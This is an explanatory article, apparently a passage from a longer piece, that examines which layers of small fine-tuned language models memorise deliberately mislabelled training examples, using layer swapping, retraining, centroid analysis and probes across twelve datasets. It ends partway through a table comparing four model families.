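Changing eight layers, two thirds of the model, is not enough by itself to remove all the wrong labels. Layers 5 to 8 belong to all five possible eight-layer windows, so the cells for these layers give the mean over all five positions. This mean is 0.7 on RTE and 0.9 on SST-2 for swapping, and 0.4 on RTE and 0.7 on SST-2 for retraining.

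These patterns are more complicated than those of a model in which all layers contribute equally. Suppose the job sentence enters a twelve-layer toy model with a score of +3, and each layer pushes it down by 1, so that it leaves with −9. If $k$ layers are replaced with ones that add nothing, the final score is

$$3 - (12 - k) = k - 9,$$

which is above zero only when at least ten layers change. If every noisy example worked like this, the memorisation error would be 0 for any window of up to nine layers and 1.0 for any longer one. The errors for OPT rise gradually instead, so some wrong labels must be much easier to remove than others. They also depend on the window's position, so the layers are not interchangeable.

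### Where "seven to ten layers" comes from

Dankers and Titov report that, across the two datasets, fully reversing the memorisation takes changes to seven to ten layers. They do not explain how they counted, but the range exactly matches the results for the bottom windows. On RTE, the error first reaches 1.0 when eight layers are swapped or ten are retrained. On SST-2, it first reaches 1.0 at seven layers in both tests.

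The number of layers that must change depends on whether we start from the bottom or the top, and on what share of the wrong labels we want to remove. The next table gives the smallest number of layers for which the rounded error reaches 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, counting first from the bottom and then from the top.

| Dataset and test | Error of 0.5 (bottom / top) | Error of 0.9 (bottom / top) | Error of 1.0 (bottom / top) |
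|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, swapping | 3 / 8 | 7 / 11 | 8 / 12 |
| RTE, retraining | 6 / 10 | 8 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| SST-2, swapping | 4 / 7 | 6 / 10 | 7 / 11 |
| SST-2, retraining | 4 / 8 | 6 / 12 | 7 / 12 |

The number of layers that must change ranges from three to all twelve, depending on the threshold and on which end of the network the changes start from. The figure of seven to ten applies to a strict threshold when starting from the bottom, which requires fewer layers than starting from the top. The same threshold requires eleven or twelve layers from the top. Changing three to six layers from the bottom is enough to remove half of the wrong labels, so most of the remaining layers are needed for a minority of examples whose wrong labels are harder to remove.

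Even an error of 1.0 may not mean that all the memorised labels were removed. The figure is rounded, so the true value could be as low as 0.95, which would leave about 19 of the removable wrong labels on RTE and about 50 on SST-2. For retraining, the scaled measure also leaves out the wrong labels that a fully retrained model still predicts by mistake.

The choice of test matters little on SST-2 but a lot on RTE. On RTE, changing the bottom four layers gives an error of 0.6 with swapping but only 0.1 with retraining. This is probably partly because the swapped-in layers, unlike the retrained ones, can push predictions towards the right labels. The larger side effects of retraining cannot explain the difference, since they should make retraining remove more of the wrong labels.

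On RTE, retraining every layer except layer 1 gives an error of 0.6, which means that 40% of the wrong labels that full retraining would remove are still there. Retraining only layer 1 removes almost none. Layer 1 is therefore not necessary for most of the wrong labels, but it can preserve many of them even when the other eleven layers are reset to their pretrained weights and trained only on clean examples. It may have learned to make a noisy example resemble examples of its wrong class, so that the retrained layers above it misclassify the example without having been trained on its wrong label. Swapping the same eleven layers instead of retraining them gives an error of 0.9, perhaps because the replacement layers recognise the example and correct most of the effect.

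This disagreement is much more about how many layers must change than about which layers matter most. Across all models and datasets, the layer scores from swapping and retraining have a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means both tests rank the layers identically.

### Could single examples be more localised?

All of these figures are averages over the noisy examples and three training seeds, so some individual memories could be more localised than the figures indicate. Dankers and Titov treat the weak effect of single-layer changes as preliminary evidence against this.

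The printed grids allow a stronger version of this argument. If every wrong label depended on exactly one layer, though not always the same one, each label would disappear in just one of the twelve single-layer tests, and the twelve errors would add up to 1.0. If some labels had two or more necessary layers, they would be counted more than once and the sum would be higher. The sum therefore sets an upper limit:

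$$\text{share of noisy examples with a necessary layer} \;\le\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} E(\{\ell\}).$$

For swapping, the printed errors add up to 0.2 on both datasets. Some of the zeros will be small positive numbers rounded down, but the largest sum that rounding allows is 0.8. So at least 20% of the noisy examples, and probably many more, have no single layer whose replacement would remove their wrong label. For retraining, the largest possible sums are 0.6 on RTE and 0.7 on SST-2, so at least 40% of the noisy examples on RTE and 30% on SST-2 have no necessary layer.

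Changing the layers together also has a much larger effect than changing them separately. Retraining any one of the bottom six layers on SST-2 gives an error below 0.05, so the six errors add up to less than 0.3. Retraining all six at once gives an error of 0.9. Most of the labels lost in the joint retraining must therefore have survived each single-layer change, as we would expect if the other layers can compensate for a change to one.

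A particular label could still depend on two or three layers. On RTE, swapping layers 1–3 gives an error of 0.5, which implies that about half of the wrong labels can be removed by changing no more than three layers. The range of seven to ten layers is how many must change before nearly all the labels in the group are gone, and it doesn't apply to each label individually.

The restriction to consecutive layers may also make the count too high. Twelve layers can form 4,095 sets, and Dankers and Titov tested only the 78 that are unbroken runs, including 11 of the 66 possible pairs. Suppose layers 1 and 10 can each produce a certain wrong label without the other. Changing those two layers would remove the label, but the shortest window that includes both has ten layers. If all the labels depended on this pair, the error for bottom windows would stay near zero up to nine layers and then jump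 to 1.0. The measured error did not follow that pattern. Different labels could still depend on different pairs of distant layers, and testing only consecutive layers would not show this.

Dankers also notes in the thesis that changing a whole layer may change more than necessary, because a layer contains many more weights than those involved in memorising the noisy examples. Each layer in these models has about seven million weights, so counting layers gives little indication of how many weights a memory occupies.

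### The other ten datasets

The single-layer result covers all twelve datasets and all four models, but the range of seven to ten layers comes from one model on two datasets. Dankers and Titov write that their overall results echo the findings for RTE and SST-2. As evidence, they report that single-layer changes have little effect elsewhere too, and that which layers matter varies between tasks. Neither finding shows how many layers must change. Two datasets could both have single-layer errors below 15%, even if one lost nearly all its wrong labels after four layers were changed and the other only after eleven.

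The missing counts can't be recovered from the averaged layer scores for the other datasets either, because those scores combine windows of every length. A layer could score 0.5 because short windows already remove half of the labels, or because short windows remove none and long ones remove all of them. Dankers and Titov show grids for three datasets for a larger, 24-layer version of OPT, but these grids use shades of colour without numbers.

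Dankers's public code for the experiments, *memorisation_localisation*, includes scripts for training the models and running each test, and notebooks for plotting the results. Its instructions don't include layer counts for the other datasets, but anyone could use the code to produce them. Each comparison needs two fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning one of the 12-layer models takes between one and six hours on a consumer graphics card, and swapping layers between the two requires no further training.

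## What happens to a mislabelled example as it passes through the layers?

Dankers and Titov used a method they call centroid analysis to follow the hidden states of mislabelled examples from layer to layer. They wanted to find out at which layer a sentence like "I love that you found a new job" stops resembling the positive examples, and whether it does so suddenly. They couldn't learn this by counting the wrong labels that disappear when layers change, because that count gives only the end result.

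### The centroid analysis

The analysis takes one layer and two classes at a time. Suppose we want to follow sentences that were originally positive but carry the label "negative". The steps at layer $\ell$ are:

1. Average the hidden states of the negative examples. This mean is the centroid of the assigned class, $c_a$.
2. Average the hidden states of the positive examples to get the centroid of the original class, $c_b$.
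3. Draw a straight line through the two centroids and project every example onto it, which means finding the point on the line closest to the example.
4. Express the position of that point as a fraction of the distance between the centroids.

In a formula, the position of example $x$ is

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{(h_\ell(x) - c_a)\cdot(c_b - c_a)}{\lVert c_b - c_a \rVert^2},$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the example's hidden state and the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. An example level with the centroid of its original class has a position of 1, and one level with the centroid of its assigned class has a position of 0.

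The hidden states of the 12-layer models contain 768 numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. At layer 3, let the negative centroid be (1, 2), the positive centroid (5, 5) and the job sentence (4, 6). Measured from the negative centroid, the positive one is at (4, 3) and the sentence at (3, 4), so

$$s_3 = \frac{3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 3}{4^2 + 3^2} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96.$$

The sentence is almost level with the average positive example. At layer 9, let the negative centroid be (0, 0), the positive centroid (6, 8) and the sentence (−2, 4). Then

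$$s_9 = \frac{(-2) \cdot 6 + 4 \cdot 8}{6^2 + 8^2} = \frac{20}{100} = 0.2,$$

and the sentence has gone most of the way to the negative class.

Dankers and Titov summarise each analysis with two statistics. The *crossing* is the first layer at which the mean position of the noisy examples is below 0.5, which means they are closer on average to their assigned class than to their original one. *Classification initiation* is the first layer at which the two classes no longer overlap along the line. The published plots show the interval that contains 75% of each group, so some examples outside it may still be on the wrong side when two classes appear separate.

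For datasets with more than two classes, the researchers repeat the procedure for every combination of original and assigned class. The Reuters dataset has eight topics, and therefore 56 combinations, but only about 750 noisy examples, or roughly 13 per combination.

### A gradual drift

In all four model families, the mislabelled examples move from their original class to their assigned class over many layers, usually starting in the lowest ones. The two classes largely overlap in layer 1 and are fully separate by layer 12.

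The generalisation-first hypothesis instead predicts that the job sentence would stay close to 1 through most of the model and drop only near the end, as mislabelled images did in the earlier vision experiments.

The drift is more gradual for some datasets than for others. In BERT, the mislabelled examples of ImplicitHate move gradually, while those of RTE move mostly within fewer layers. TREC and MRPC differ in the same way in Pythia. Dankers and Titov call RTE and MRPC "relatively localised" in these cases, but the drift still involves several layers.

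A smooth average could also hide sudden changes. If every noisy example jumped from 1 to 0 in a single layer, but that layer varied between examples, the mean position would still decline gradually. When the mean reached 0.5, half of the examples would be at 1 and half at 0. The analysis therefore shows a gradual drift only in the group's average.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence about where the drift ends. The researchers fine-tuned three other language models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the much larger Qwen3-1.7B, on text datasets in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. One of the scores they tested is closely related to the centroid analysis. It compares an example's final hidden state with the mean of its labelled class and with the nearest mean of any other class. If mislabelled texts stayed near their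 original class, this score would expose them. After full training, however, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. By the final layer, most mislabelled texts evidently lie about as close to their assigned class as correctly labelled texts do. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception on a dataset of news articles, where the figure was 73%.

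Noisy examples can still be distinguished from clean ones. Dankers and Titov's probes for doing so typically did no worse in deep layers than in shallow ones. Li and colleagues also reached 72% with a method that compares which weights each example would change most in a further training step. A noisy example can therefore end up near the centroid of its assigned class and still differ from the other examples there in directions other than the line between the centroids.

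### Replacing half of the model

If the drift explains why changing the low layers works best, replacing layers 7 to 12 should be too late for noisy examples that have crossed by layer 6.

Dankers and Titov tested this by building two mixed models for each dataset. One combines the bottom six layers of the original-label model with the top six of the noisy-label model, and the other does the reverse. They then repeated the centroid analysis on both.

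For OPT-125m, replacing the bottom six layers kept the noisy examples closer, on average, to their original class on all twelve datasets. Replacing the top six did so on only four (TREC, Reuters, Emotion and Stormfront). On some of the other eight, including WiC, RTE and MRPC, the noisy examples had clearly crossed to the class of their wrong label before they reached the replaced layers. The new layers came from a model that had learned the correct labels for these examples, but they didn't move the examples back to their original class.

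These results are averages, so a minority of examples may behave differently. On SST-2, for example, swapping the top six layers removes about 40% of the wrong labels, even though the average noisy example ends up on the wrong side.

### Do the early layers store the memory or steer the later ones?

The bottom six layers might store the wrong labels, or they might only add a signal to the hidden state that the later layers have learned to respond to by pushing the model towards the wrong class.

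Three toy models, each with twelve layers, can show how these explanations differ. In each model, the job sentence has a score of +3 before the first layer and −5 after the last. A negative score means the model answers "negative". The replacement layers add nothing to the score.

| How the toy model produces −5 | Score with bottom six replaced | Score with top six replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Storing: layer 2 pushes by −8 | +3 | −5 |
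| Steering: layer 2 adds a signal, and layer 10 responds to it by pushing by −8 | +3 | +3 |
| Both: layer 2 pushes by −4 and adds a signal, and layer 10 responds by pushing by −4 | +3 | −1 |

Replacing the bottom six layers gives the same score in all three models, so OPT's consistent result on the twelve datasets cannot show which explanation is right. Replacing the top six layers can distinguish the two explanations. The noisy examples would still move all the way to their assigned class if the lower layers stored the whole memory, but would stay with their original class on every dataset if those layers only added a signal.

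When OPT's top six layers are replaced, the noisy examples tend to stay about where they were after layer 6 and don't necessarily move closer to their assigned class. This most resembles the toy model that combines storing and steering. On eight datasets, the lower half alone moves the average noisy example more than halfway to its assigned class, which goes beyond steering. But the upper half must supply the rest of the movement, and it does so only if it comes from a model trained on the wrong labels. On the other four datasets, the lower half alone doesn't move the average noisy example past halfway, so the upper half matters more.

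The noisy-label model's upper layers also have some effect without its lower ones. When the bottom six layers come from the original-label model, the noisy-label model's top six still shift the noisy examples somewhat, but not far enough to reach the wrong class. The top layers must therefore respond to some trace of these examples in hidden states that lack the signal from the noisy-label model's lower layers. This makes a return to the original label weak evidence that the memory is gone. Dankers and Titov warn that editing weights locally does not necessarily erase what a model has memorised, even when the predicted label changes.

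Later layers don't always need to learn a special response, since layer 1 alone preserved many of RTE's wrong labels when the layers above it were retrained on clean examples. Steering probably ranges from a signal that affects only specially trained layers to a change that makes a sentence look so much like its wrong class that any layer trained on the task will misclassify it.

The half-and-half experiment splits the model only once, between layers 6 and 7, so it can't show whether the lower half's contribution comes mostly from layer 1 or from all six layers. The centroid plots don't show this either. Swapping and retraining give the first few layers the highest scores, but the positions of noisy examples do not consistently change most in those layers. A small early change may have a disproportionately large effect if later layers amplify it.

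### Checking the projection with class probes

Reducing a hidden state from 768 numbers to a position on a line discards nearly all of its information. In the invented example, the job sentence's position of 0.2 at layer 9 does not reflect its distance from the line, which is 4 units, or almost half the distance between the centroids.

For the crossing, this loss matters less than one might expect. Some algebra gives

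$$\lVert h - c_a \rVert^2 - \lVert h - c_b \rVert^2 = (2s - 1)\,\lVert c_b - c_a \rVert^2,$$

so an example has a position below 0.5 exactly when it is closer to the assigned class's centroid in the full space. The real weakness is that centroids describe classes poorly if the examples are widely scattered, or if the boundary between the classes is curved. The unit of measurement also changes from layer to layer. In Pythia's early layers on CoLA, the two centroids nearly coincide, and small differences between hidden states then become large differences in position. Dankers and Titov consider the analysis an extreme simplification, which they use to explain their other results and not as a localisation technique.

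As a check, they trained probes to predict an example's class from its hidden state at each layer. These differ from the probes described earlier, which predict whether an example is noisy. One set of class probes learned from the original labels and the other from the labels used in fine-tuning, including the wrong ones. The researchers then looked for two events:

- On noisy examples, the first layer at which the probe for the wrong labels outperforms the probe for the original labels by ten percentage points of F1. This is the counterpart of the crossing, and the two have a rank correlation of 0.84.
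- On clean examples, the layer at which the probe reaches an F1 score of 90%, after an adjustment for random guessing. This is the counterpart of classification initiation, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

The correlations mean that the two methods put the cases in a similar order, from early to late, but the events may still happen at different layers. The probes can use all 768 numbers, so their agreement with the centroid analysis makes it unlikely that the order is an accident of the projection. But because both methods read the same hidden states and neither changes the model, their agreement adds no evidence about which layers cause the wrong answer.

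A successful probe also means something different for each kind of label. Because the wrong labels are random, a probe can recover them for examples it was not trained on only if fine-tuning has encoded them in the hidden states. An original label is partly readable from the words themselves, and a layer that has learned nothing may still pass those words on. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) built a probe from an image network's hidden states and its partly wrong training labels, then tested it on new images. The probe did far better than chance even on networks with random initial weights. In the earliest layers of the image network ResNet-18, when many labels were wrong, the probe on the untrained network was more accurate than the network became at any point in training. Finding the original label of the job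 sentence with a probe in layer 2 is therefore poor evidence that layer 2 has learned to recognise sentiment.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also found that information about the true classes survives memorisation. As the networks fitted the wrong labels, their accuracy on new images fell steeply, while the accuracy of probes on the best layers usually fell less. In many cases, they could improve a network without further training by replacing its final weights with ones derived from a simple linear probe. The last hidden layer evidently still contained useful information about the true classes that the network's output no longer reflected.

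### Wrong answers in arithmetic and two-step reasoning

A model might recognise the sentiment of the job sentence from a single word. But adding two numbers requires intermediate steps, so a researcher can check whether a model still carries them out for a problem whose wrong answer it has memorised. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reason to Rote*, using small transformers they trained from scratch on two tasks.

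The first task is adding two four-digit numbers. A four-layer model was trained on 40,000 sums, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. Every digit of the wrong answer differed from the correct digit in the same place, so the model could not get any part of it by adding. The second task is answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data states that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and an eight-layer model must combine the two facts. Some of these training questions also had a random wrong answer.

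By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still solved nearly all new problems. Earlier in training, the addition model gave the *correct* answer to almost all of the mislabelled sums, though it had never seen those answers. It started to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 of its 12,000 training steps. Liu and Lu (2026) found a different order in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones at the very start. Liu and Lu attribute this to computing each update from the whole training set at once, which can give the wrong labels a stronger training signal per example.

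Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's hidden state, to see what the addition model computes before it produces a memorised answer. For the mislabelled sums, the third layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. After the fourth and last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. They found the same sequence in a much larger network, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its weights and training it on the same task.

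This is closer to the generalisation-first hypothesis than anything in the centroid plots for OPT. The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because these models had no pretraining and have only four layers, so the last layer is a quarter of the model. The logit lens can also miss a wrong answer that earlier layers have encoded in a form the output step can't decode.

The models use the correct intermediate results even to produce memorised answers that contradict them. In a two-step question such as the one about Adam, a model that has memorised a wrong answer could in principle go straight from the wording to that answer, without identifying Drew. To test whether it does, Du and colleagues trained linear probes to find Drew's identity in the hidden states, removed the directions that the probes used, and let the model continue from the altered states. The probability of the memorised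 answer fell substantially, although less than that of correct answers to new questions. Using the intermediate result in this way is a form of steering, since a later layer produces the wrong answer in response to what an earlier layer computed for the ordinary task.

Du and colleagues describe the memories as having a *distributed encoding*, in which many words and intermediate results each contribute to the memorised answer, so the rest may be enough when some are missing. They contrast this with a look-up mechanism, which would use particular words or intermediate results as a key and would fail if any part of the key were missing. To distinguish the two, they disabled attention heads, the units through which a layer moves information between tokens. In the two-step task, disabling the heads that read the person or either of the relations badly damaged the correct answers but affected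 the memorised ones less. In the addition task, the heads that read the leading digits of the two numbers were crucial for the first digit of a correct sum. The memorised answers depended about equally on those heads and on the ones that read the second digits, and disabling either group did only moderate damage.

"Distributed" here means spread over the parts of the input and the results computed from them, not over layers, so a memory could draw on every digit of a sum and still depend on a single layer. In the addition model, the memorised answers seem to depend mostly on the higher layers. Du and colleagues took the activations of the feed-forward neurons from a checkpoint saved before the model had memorised the wrong answers, and inserted them into the final model one layer at a time. Replacing the activations in the higher layers sharply reduced memorisation and left the model's answers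 to new sums almost unaffected. Replacing them in the lower layers had much less effect.

The changes to individual neurons were small and specific. One neuron, for example, was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, both before and after memorisation. But its activation for 3536 + 4028, which is 7564 but was labelled 6108 in the training data, fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

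## Why do the important layers differ between datasets?

In OPT-125m, the lowest layers have the most influence on the wrong labels of RTE, while on SST-2 the middle layers matter as well. To compare all twelve datasets, Dankers and Titov condensed the layer scores into one number, the memorisation centre of gravity, and looked for a dataset property that might explain why it varies.

### The memorisation centre of gravity

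The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's relevance:

$$\text{M-CoG} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \alpha_i \, i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} r_j}.$$

For swapping and retraining, $r_i$ is the mean memorisation error of the windows that include layer $i$. Suppose a model with four layers has the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to 2, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the centre of gravity is

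$$0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 3 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 2.0.$$

Equal scores across four layers would give 2.5, so this model's memorisation is weighted towards the early layers. With twelve layers, equal scores would give (1 + 2 + … + 12) / 12 = 6.5.

We would therefore expect a value near 6.5 if memorisation were spread evenly, but that value doesn't prove an even spread. The result would also be 6.5 if layers 6 and 7 were both necessary and no other layer mattered, though the weak effect of single-layer changes rules out that case. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used the same kind of average to locate linguistic information, and also reported a second number for how unevenly the weights were distributed. The memorisation centre of gravity is reported without a second number of this kind.

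The centre of gravity also has a narrower range than 1 to 12. It would be about 4.3 if layer 1 held the entire memory and about 8.7 if layer 12 did, because a layer's score partly reflects its neighbours' influence and every layer's average includes the same error of 1.0 for changing all twelve layers. A difference of half a layer between two datasets is therefore more than a tenth of this range.

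The centre of gravity indicates which layers matter most, not how many must change. For OPT on RTE, the centre of gravity calculated from the printed errors is about 5.9 for swapping and 5.8 for retraining, yet removing half of the wrong labels takes three bottom layers with swapping and six with retraining. On SST-2, the values are about 6.1 and 6.0. Memories of a dataset with a low centre of gravity can be harder to remove than memories of a dataset with a higher one.

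### The order of the datasets

The values for retraining lie roughly between 5 and 6.5, mostly a little below the middle. Early layers matter more than late ones in almost every case, and the difference is largest for the language-understanding tasks, such as RTE (textual entailment) and WiC (word senses). Later layers matter more for the topic datasets, TREC and Reuters, and for several of the sentiment and hate-speech datasets than they do for the language-understanding tasks. In OPT, the scores for Stormfront rise slightly towards the top layers. The order of the datasets is similar in all four model families.

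Swapping and retraining rank the datasets by centre of gravity in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The less reliable tests agree less with swapping, with correlations of 0.79 for forgetting gradients and 0.55 for probes that tell noisy from clean examples. The probes also place more weight on deeper layers overall.

In the centroid analysis, datasets also differ in whether the two classes separate before the average noisy example crosses to its wrong class. On many of the language-understanding tasks, the crossing comes first. On the topic datasets, the classes separate early and the crossing comes late. On the sentiment and hate-speech datasets, the separation and the crossing are closer together. However, the layer where the classes separate does not determine the layer where the crossing happens, since SST-5 and Emotion have similar separation points but different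 crossing points.

### Why the order was unexpected

Dankers and Titov found this order somewhat surprising. Researchers usually consider entailment more complex than topic recognition, and assume that models handle more complex tasks in later layers. If a model memorised wrong labels in the same layers that handle the task, the wrong labels in RTE should depend on later layers than those in Reuters.

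The assumption comes largely from probing. Tenney and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained probes that could draw on all its layers, with a learned weight for each layer. The centre of gravity of these layer weights was lowest for parts of speech, higher for sentence structure and highest for coreference (which words refer to the same thing). *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed nine tasks through BERT's pretraining with a similar method and found that topic information moved to lower layers, while information about sentiment and entailment moved to higher ones. Dankers and Titov put the resulting centres at about layer 4 or 5 for topic and layer 11 for entailment.

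The order for memorisation is not simply the reverse of this. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found information about both sentiment and entailment in the higher layers, but wrong sentiment labels depend on later layers than wrong entailment labels do. The probes also measured where correct information can be read from a pretrained model, which may not be where a fine-tuned model produces a wrong answer.

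The expectation is also open to doubt. Tenney and colleagues found that the weights for some semantic tasks were nearly uniform across layers, and that probes could classify many examples from the first few layers, probably by using simple cues. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that there is no conclusive evidence that linguistic tasks are neatly divided between layers.

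Later studies disagree about whether harder problems use more layers:

- *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models identify the valid answer options, such as "positive" and "negative", in early layers and leave the choice between them to later ones.
- *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the depth of computation did not depend on the difficulty of mathematics problems or on the number of steps they required.
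- *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found little difference between everyday language understanding, school mathematics and competition problems.
- *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found mixed results for fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models. When fine-tuning did not have to preserve the models' general language ability, they reached plausible answers earlier on easier versions of a reasoning task.

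The last result is the most relevant because the Edinburgh models were also fine-tuned without that constraint. It gives some support to the idea that a harder task needs more layers, but it concerns answers that follow from the input, not arbitrary labels the model has to memorise.

### Better generalisation, deeper memorisation

Dankers and Titov propose that the better a model generalises to new examples of a task, the more its later layers contribute to memorising the exceptions. They measured generalisation in two ways.

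The *validation score* is the noisy-label model's accuracy on unseen data, relative to random guessing. The *generalisation score* comes from separate models, each trained on a random half of a dataset and tested on the other half. The researchers repeated this 30 times, so each example was left out about 15 times. The score is the share of examples whose label gets a higher probability than random guessing would give it, from models that weren't trained on that example.

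The table gives the rank correlations of both scores with two measures of memorisation depth. A correlation of 1 would mean that datasets with better generalisation always had deeper memorisation.

| Depth measure and score | All models | BERT | OPT | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, generalisation score | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Centre of gravity, generalisation score | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
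| Crossing, validation score | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Centre of gravity, validation score | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Most of the correlations are higher within a single model than over all models together. We would expect this if the datasets fall in a similar order in each model but the overall depth of memorisation differs between models. All the correlations are positive, and only the 0.52 for OPT is not statistically significant. They are imprecise, however, because each model contributes only twelve datasets. A correlation of 0.69 from twelve cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Pooling the models gives 48 cases, but these are not independent, since they come from the same twelve datasets.

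The higher correlations for the crossing are also less informative than they look. In a toy model with twelve layers, suppose every layer pushes a mislabelled sentence towards "negative" by 1. A sentence that starts with a score of +3, because the word "love" is strong evidence for "positive", falls below zero after layer 4. A sentence that starts at +0.5, because the model has little idea of the right answer, crosses after layer 1. The memory is spread equally over the layers in both cases, but the crossing comes later for the sentence that the model understands better. The centre of gravity would be 6.5 in both cases, so its correlation with generalisation, though weaker, is better evidence that the layers play different roles.

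One plausible reason why good generalisation would push memorisation deeper is that a model that cannot find a general rule has to memorise many of the clean examples too. It then has no reliable first answer to override, and can start to fit all the labels, right and wrong, from the lowest layers. Consistent with this account, the probes that distinguish noisy from clean examples perform poorly on the language-understanding tasks. Dankers and Titov suggest that the two kinds of example may be more alike in those tasks.

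*Reason to Rote* studied the opposite extreme, small models that solved nearly all new problems. In the eight-layer model for two-step questions, the correct answers to new questions started to become readable at the third layer, and the memorised wrong answers only at the fifth. Du and colleagues also traced which attention heads and feed-forward parts the model used. The parts that produced correct answers seemed to be a subset of those that produced memorised ones. If a memory builds on the ordinary computation in this way, some of it has to come later. However, the study included no task on which the models generalised badly, so it cannot show whether memorisation would then move to earlier layers.

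*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points to a different explanation. It compared models fine-tuned with and without noise on sentiment, question answering and translation. The noise generally distorted the hidden states most in the layers that held the most information about the task. If memorisation followed the same rule, the important layers for entailment should again be later than those for topic, contrary to the Edinburgh results. But the comparison used evaluation examples, not the mislabelled training examples, and a large difference in a late layer may have accumulated from small changes in earlier ones, so it doesn't show which layers would have to change to remove a wrong label.

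Cause and effect could also run the other way. Memorising wrong labels in the early layers might damage features that the model needs for new examples, and so lower its validation score. The generalisation score comes from separate models, so this objection applies less to it, and its correlations are about as high.

The evidence supports only a weaker form of the generalisation-first hypothesis. Dankers and Titov do not find the pattern within every task, but they find a tendency across tasks, which becomes stronger as the model generalises better. On TREC, a model largely tells the classes apart before it moves the noisy examples to the wrong classes, as the hypothesis predicts, but on RTE the order is reversed. Even on the tasks with the deepest memorisation, the early layers usually matter about as much as the late ones, so the revised hypothesis does not imply that changing only the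 last layers would remove the wrong labels.

### Is it only the number of classes?

All five language-understanding datasets have two classes, while five of the other seven have between five and eight. The five datasets with more classes also have five of the six latest crossings. Whether a dataset has more than two classes would therefore have a rank correlation of between 0.61 and 0.86 with the order of the crossings, about as high as the correlation with generalisation.

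To test this alternative, Dankers and Titov reduced SST-5, Emotion, ImplicitHate, TREC and Reuters to their two most frequent classes. They again gave 15% of the examples wrong labels, then repeated layer swapping and the centroid analysis. The centres of gravity before and after the reduction had a rank correlation of 0.84 across the four models. The average absolute change was 0.16, and the average net change was 0.05 because some centres rose and others fell.

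The crossing came 0.85 layers earlier on average, so the number of classes may have a small effect. But the datasets kept nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, and still differed clearly from the language-understanding tasks. SST-2 and Stormfront also support the conclusion that the number of classes explains little of the difference. Both originally had two classes, yet later layers matter more for them than for a typical language-understanding dataset.

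The control is less conclusive than these correlations suggest. It used one training seed, and an average change of 0.16 is not much smaller than the difference of about 0.2 between RTE and SST-2 in OPT. It also addresses only the depth of memorisation, but the number of classes can affect the generalisation measures too. To count towards the generalisation score, an example's label needs a probability above 0.5 with two classes, but only above 0.125 with the eight topics of Reuters. The validation score may have a similar bias. If it is the percentage increase over guessing, a perfect model scores 100% with two classes and 700% with eight.

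Datasets with many classes could therefore rank high on generalisation partly because of how the scores work. Reporting the correlation with generalisation for the reduced datasets would have removed this problem, but Dankers and Titov did not report it.

### What twelve datasets cannot separate

Dataset size alone is unlikely to explain the order. CoLA and BoolQ, in the group with the earliest memorisation, both have more training examples than TREC and Reuters, in the group with the latest. Text length doesn't explain it well either, because both groups contain short and long texts. The early group has CoLA's single sentences and BoolQ's passages, and the late group has TREC's short questions and Reuters' longer news reports. Either factor could still have a smaller effect that differences between the tasks hide.

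The type of task is much harder to separate from its difficulty. Four of the five language-understanding tasks require the model to relate two pieces of text, while every dataset outside that group involves classifying a single text. A few words are often enough to recognise a topic, but whether one text follows from another depends on how the words in both combine. The need to combine information could both affect where a model memorises exceptions and make it generalise worse, in which case poor generalisation would accompany memorisation in early layers without causing it.

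A more direct test of this explanation would keep the task fixed and change how well the model generalises, for example by fine-tuning on different numbers of TREC questions. If the explanation is right, the centre of gravity should rise as performance on new questions improves. Comparing more datasets of the same kinds would not resolve this, since the two properties would still vary together. Dankers and Titov leave open which properties of a task determine whether memorisation happens in lower or higher layers.

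## Do model family and model size change the answer?

Which layers matter most depends on the model as well as the dataset. Dankers and Titov tested models from four families, with the same depth and width but different designs and pretraining, then repeated some experiments on a larger model. In every model, memorising a wrong label, such as "negative" for the job sentence, depends on many layers. The models differ mainly in how much more the early layers matter than the late ones.

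### Four families of the same size

The table shows how the four 12-layer models differ.

| Model | Design | Pretraining text | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Each token can draw on the text before and after it | Books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion tokens | 1,000,000 |
| OPT-125m | Each token draws only on earlier text | Books, stories, news, Reddit and the Pile, 180 billion tokens | unknown |
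| GPT-Neo-125m | Like OPT, but every other layer limits attention to nearby tokens | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 572,000 |
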